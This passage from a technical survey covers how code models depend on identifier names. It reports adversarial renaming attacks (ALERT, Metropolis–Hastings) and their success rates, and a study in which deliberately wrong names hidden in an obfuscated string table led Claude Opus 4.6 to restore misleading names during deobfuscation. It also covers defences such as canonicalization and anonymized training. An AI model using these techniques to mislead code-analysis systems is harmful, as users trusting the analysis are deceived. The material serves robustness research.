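CREAM also protects against renaming much less than placeholders do. Gao and colleagues' figures imply that a function-naming model keeps about 87% of its score in Java and 70% in Python when given placeholders, and renaming cannot lower that. With CREAM, CodeBERT kept 79% of its ordinary score in Java under random renaming and only 19% in Python. The comparison is rough, since the two sets of figures may not come from the same model.

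Attacks that search for harmful names still succeed, though less often. ALERT's success rate fell from 53.97% to 24.62% in vulnerability detection and from 46.43% to 20.77% in sorting programs. The success rate of a Metropolis–Hastings attack restricted to natural-looking names fell from 33.27% to 17.32% and from 4.15% to 1.21% on the same two tasks, and canonical text would reduce all four rates to zero.

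Most of CREAM's gain on renamed code comes from training the network on partial inputs and averaging several predictions, and the subtraction contributes less. With α at 0, CREAM still averages the three scores but subtracts nothing, and this version achieved 63% to 85% of the gain. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler way of combining models might also work, but they didn't compare CREAM with one.

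### Predicting new names from placeholders

UniCode, described earlier, hides the programmer's names and then has a language model choose new ones. This keeps the guarantee if the model is deterministic, but the new names add no information about the program.

The new names can still help a model that would not have inferred their meaning from the code. For example, a list is probably a queue if the program always removes its first element, and a stack if it always removes the last. The renaming model has learned this from other programs and can name the list accordingly.

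Many studies have measured how often such a model recovers the programmer's own name, because compilers usually discard variable names and people who analyse compiled programs want them back. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (2026) counts 30 studies that trained models to recover names, 11 that used classical methods, and one that used prompts.

Lacomis, Yin and colleagues (2019) built the training data for DIRE by compiling C projects from GitHub and decompiling each program twice, once with the original names and once without. They matched the variables in the two versions by the addresses of the instructions that use them. DIRE recovered 74.3% of the names exactly. The figure was 85.5% for functions whose whole body also appeared in the training data, often because many programs include the same library, and 35.3% for new functions. These numbers imply that about 78% of the test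 variables came from functions that were also in the training data. According to *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, a later model, VarBERT, reached up to 84.15%.

DIRE could also use function names, which full anonymization would remove. A name like `mystrcopy` suggests that one argument is the source of a copy and the other its destination. *DOBF* (Roziere, Lachaux and colleagues, 2021) hid every class, function and variable name in Java and Python files, and its best model recovered 49.7% of them. When only one name per file was hidden, the best result was 67.6%, which shows how much the remaining names help a model recover a hidden one.

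In *Neural Variable Name Repair*, Bagade, Baraya and colleagues (2025) also hid one name at a time, in C++ functions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, restored 6.1% of the names before fine-tuning and 43.1% after. Re-ranking its suggestions with a second model raised this to 46.0%, or about six more functions in a test set of 200. Hiding one name at a time does not guarantee robustness to renaming, because an attacker could change the suggestion by renaming the other variables.

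Exact matches understate the quality of the names, since `filename` and `fname` are equally good. But some plausible names are wrong. In a function that opens a file, DIRE named one parameter `create` where the programmer had written `is_private`. A model may perform worse with such a name than with a placeholder, as the completion experiments with slightly wrong names suggest.

### Wrong names left in view

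When a language model restores readable names while the old ones are still visible, it may copy them. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in March and April 2026. One of the two JavaScript programs tested lays out a network on the screen by making its nodes push each other apart. Guzmán Lorenzo renamed `repulsion` to `attraction` and `damping` to `amplification`, then ran an obfuscator that made the code hard to read and moved the names into an encoded string table.

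When asked to deobfuscate the program, Claude decoded the table and put the wrong names back in all eight runs. It did the same in all five runs on the other program, which finds the shortest path between two points. It also kept the wrong names in all 12 runs with four different prompts, one of which warned that the table might be adversarial. Yet Claude often understood the code. In 15 of 17 runs, by Guzmán Lorenzo's own count, it put a comment that correctly described the operation next to a variable with the wrong name.

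Asking the model for a fresh implementation instead of a deobfuscation worked better than adding a warning. `attraction` survived in one run out of five and `amplification` in none, and the wrong names disappeared from all five runs on the pathfinding program. The model evidently could choose correct names, but treated deobfuscation more like translation, in which the original words should be kept.

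The evidence is limited to two programs, with three to six runs for most conditions, but it still shows why a prompt is a poor substitute for removing the names first. An ordinary canonicalizer would not have been enough either, because it does not change strings. It would have had to decode the table and replace its entries before the model received them.

### Pre-training on obfuscated code

Roziere and colleagues designed DOBF, which trains a model to recover hidden names, mainly to pre-train models for other tasks. The usual pre-training task hides random tokens and trains the model to predict them, but many of those tokens are brackets and commas, which are easy to predict, and a hidden variable name often appears again a line later, where the model can copy it. DOBF replaces every occurrence of a name with the same placeholder, so the model has to infer the name from how the code uses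 it.

Roziere and colleagues compared DOBF with masked language modelling on the same architecture. DOBF raised MRR in Python code search from 30.8 to 38.3 and F1 in clone detection from 91.89% to 95.87%, slightly below CodeBERT's 96.50%. The search test comes from CodeXGLUE and appears to be AdvTest, whose test functions contain placeholders, which would favour a model trained on placeholders.

In *ObscuraCoder*, Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models with 255 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They made about 55 million pairs of original and obfuscated files in seven programming languages, hiding up to 90% of the names in each file, and trained the models to translate each version into the other. These pairs made up about a third of the training data. For comparison, they trained models of the same sizes on the same amount of ordinary text and code.

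The table shows Pass@1 for the largest models. The first three rows come from ReCode, a benchmark that makes harmless changes to programming problems, and the last from ordinary problems in five languages.

| Test | Ordinary training | ObscuraCoder | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed function names | 14.72% | 20.11% | 37% |
| Changed syntax | 26.20% | 35.97% | 37% |
| Changed layout | 34.70% | 45.29% | 31% |
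| Ordinary problems | 16.70% | 23.55% | 41% |

The model improved just as much on ordinary problems as on ReCode, so the results don't show that it became less sensitive to names in particular. It may just have become better at programming, though Paul and colleagues read the ReCode results as evidence that it better understood what code means. The timing of the exercise also mattered. When Paul and colleagues gave the ordinary model a shorter course of the same translation exercise after training, its score with changed function names rose only from 14.72% to 15.85%.

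Neither method guarantees that renaming identifiers will leave the model's output unchanged, because the finished model still takes names as input and can rely on them. Putting a canonicalizer in front of the model would provide that guarantee, regardless of how the model was pre-trained. Pre-training on obfuscated code could reduce the performance lost to canonicalization, because much of that loss comes from the mismatch between placeholders and ordinary training code, and such a model has already been trained on placeholders.

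### Prompts and fine-tuning

Shen and colleagues tried to reduce the reliance on names that they had measured in Face/Off. They gave the larger models the instruction described earlier to replace the names, and also gave them examples of renamed code with correct answers. In summarization with misleading names, the best prompt raised GPT-3.5-turbo's ROUGE-L score from 12.76 to about 14.08. This recovered about a fifth of the loss caused by those names, but the score was still below the model's 14.97 with placeholders.

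Fine-tuning did more. These are the ROUGE-L scores for two further models that they trained in the same way as CodeT5:

| Model | Training data | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Original | 19.50 | 13.75 | 9.84 |
| CodeBERT | Anonymized | 18.49 | 15.83 | 13.83 |
| CodeBERT | Half of each | 19.31 | 15.91 | 10.37 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Original | 22.22 | 13.63 | 12.31 |
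| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Anonymized | 20.73 | 17.87 | 15.95 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Half of each | 21.34 | 17.81 | 13.17 |

Training on anonymized code roughly halved the gap between scores on code with original names and code with misleading names, from 9.66 to 4.66 points for CodeBERT and from 9.91 to 4.78 for DeepSeek-Coder. Mixed training narrowed the gap much less, as it did for CodeT5.

Both models still scored higher with real names than with placeholders, even when their fine-tuning data contained only placeholders. They had learned to use names in pre-training and kept this ability through fine-tuning. A developer who has fine-tuned a model on anonymized code can therefore still choose whether to give it real names or placeholders. Placeholders give the higher average score when more than 57% of the inputs have these misleading names for CodeBERT, 60% for DeepSeek-Coder and 27%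 for CodeT5.
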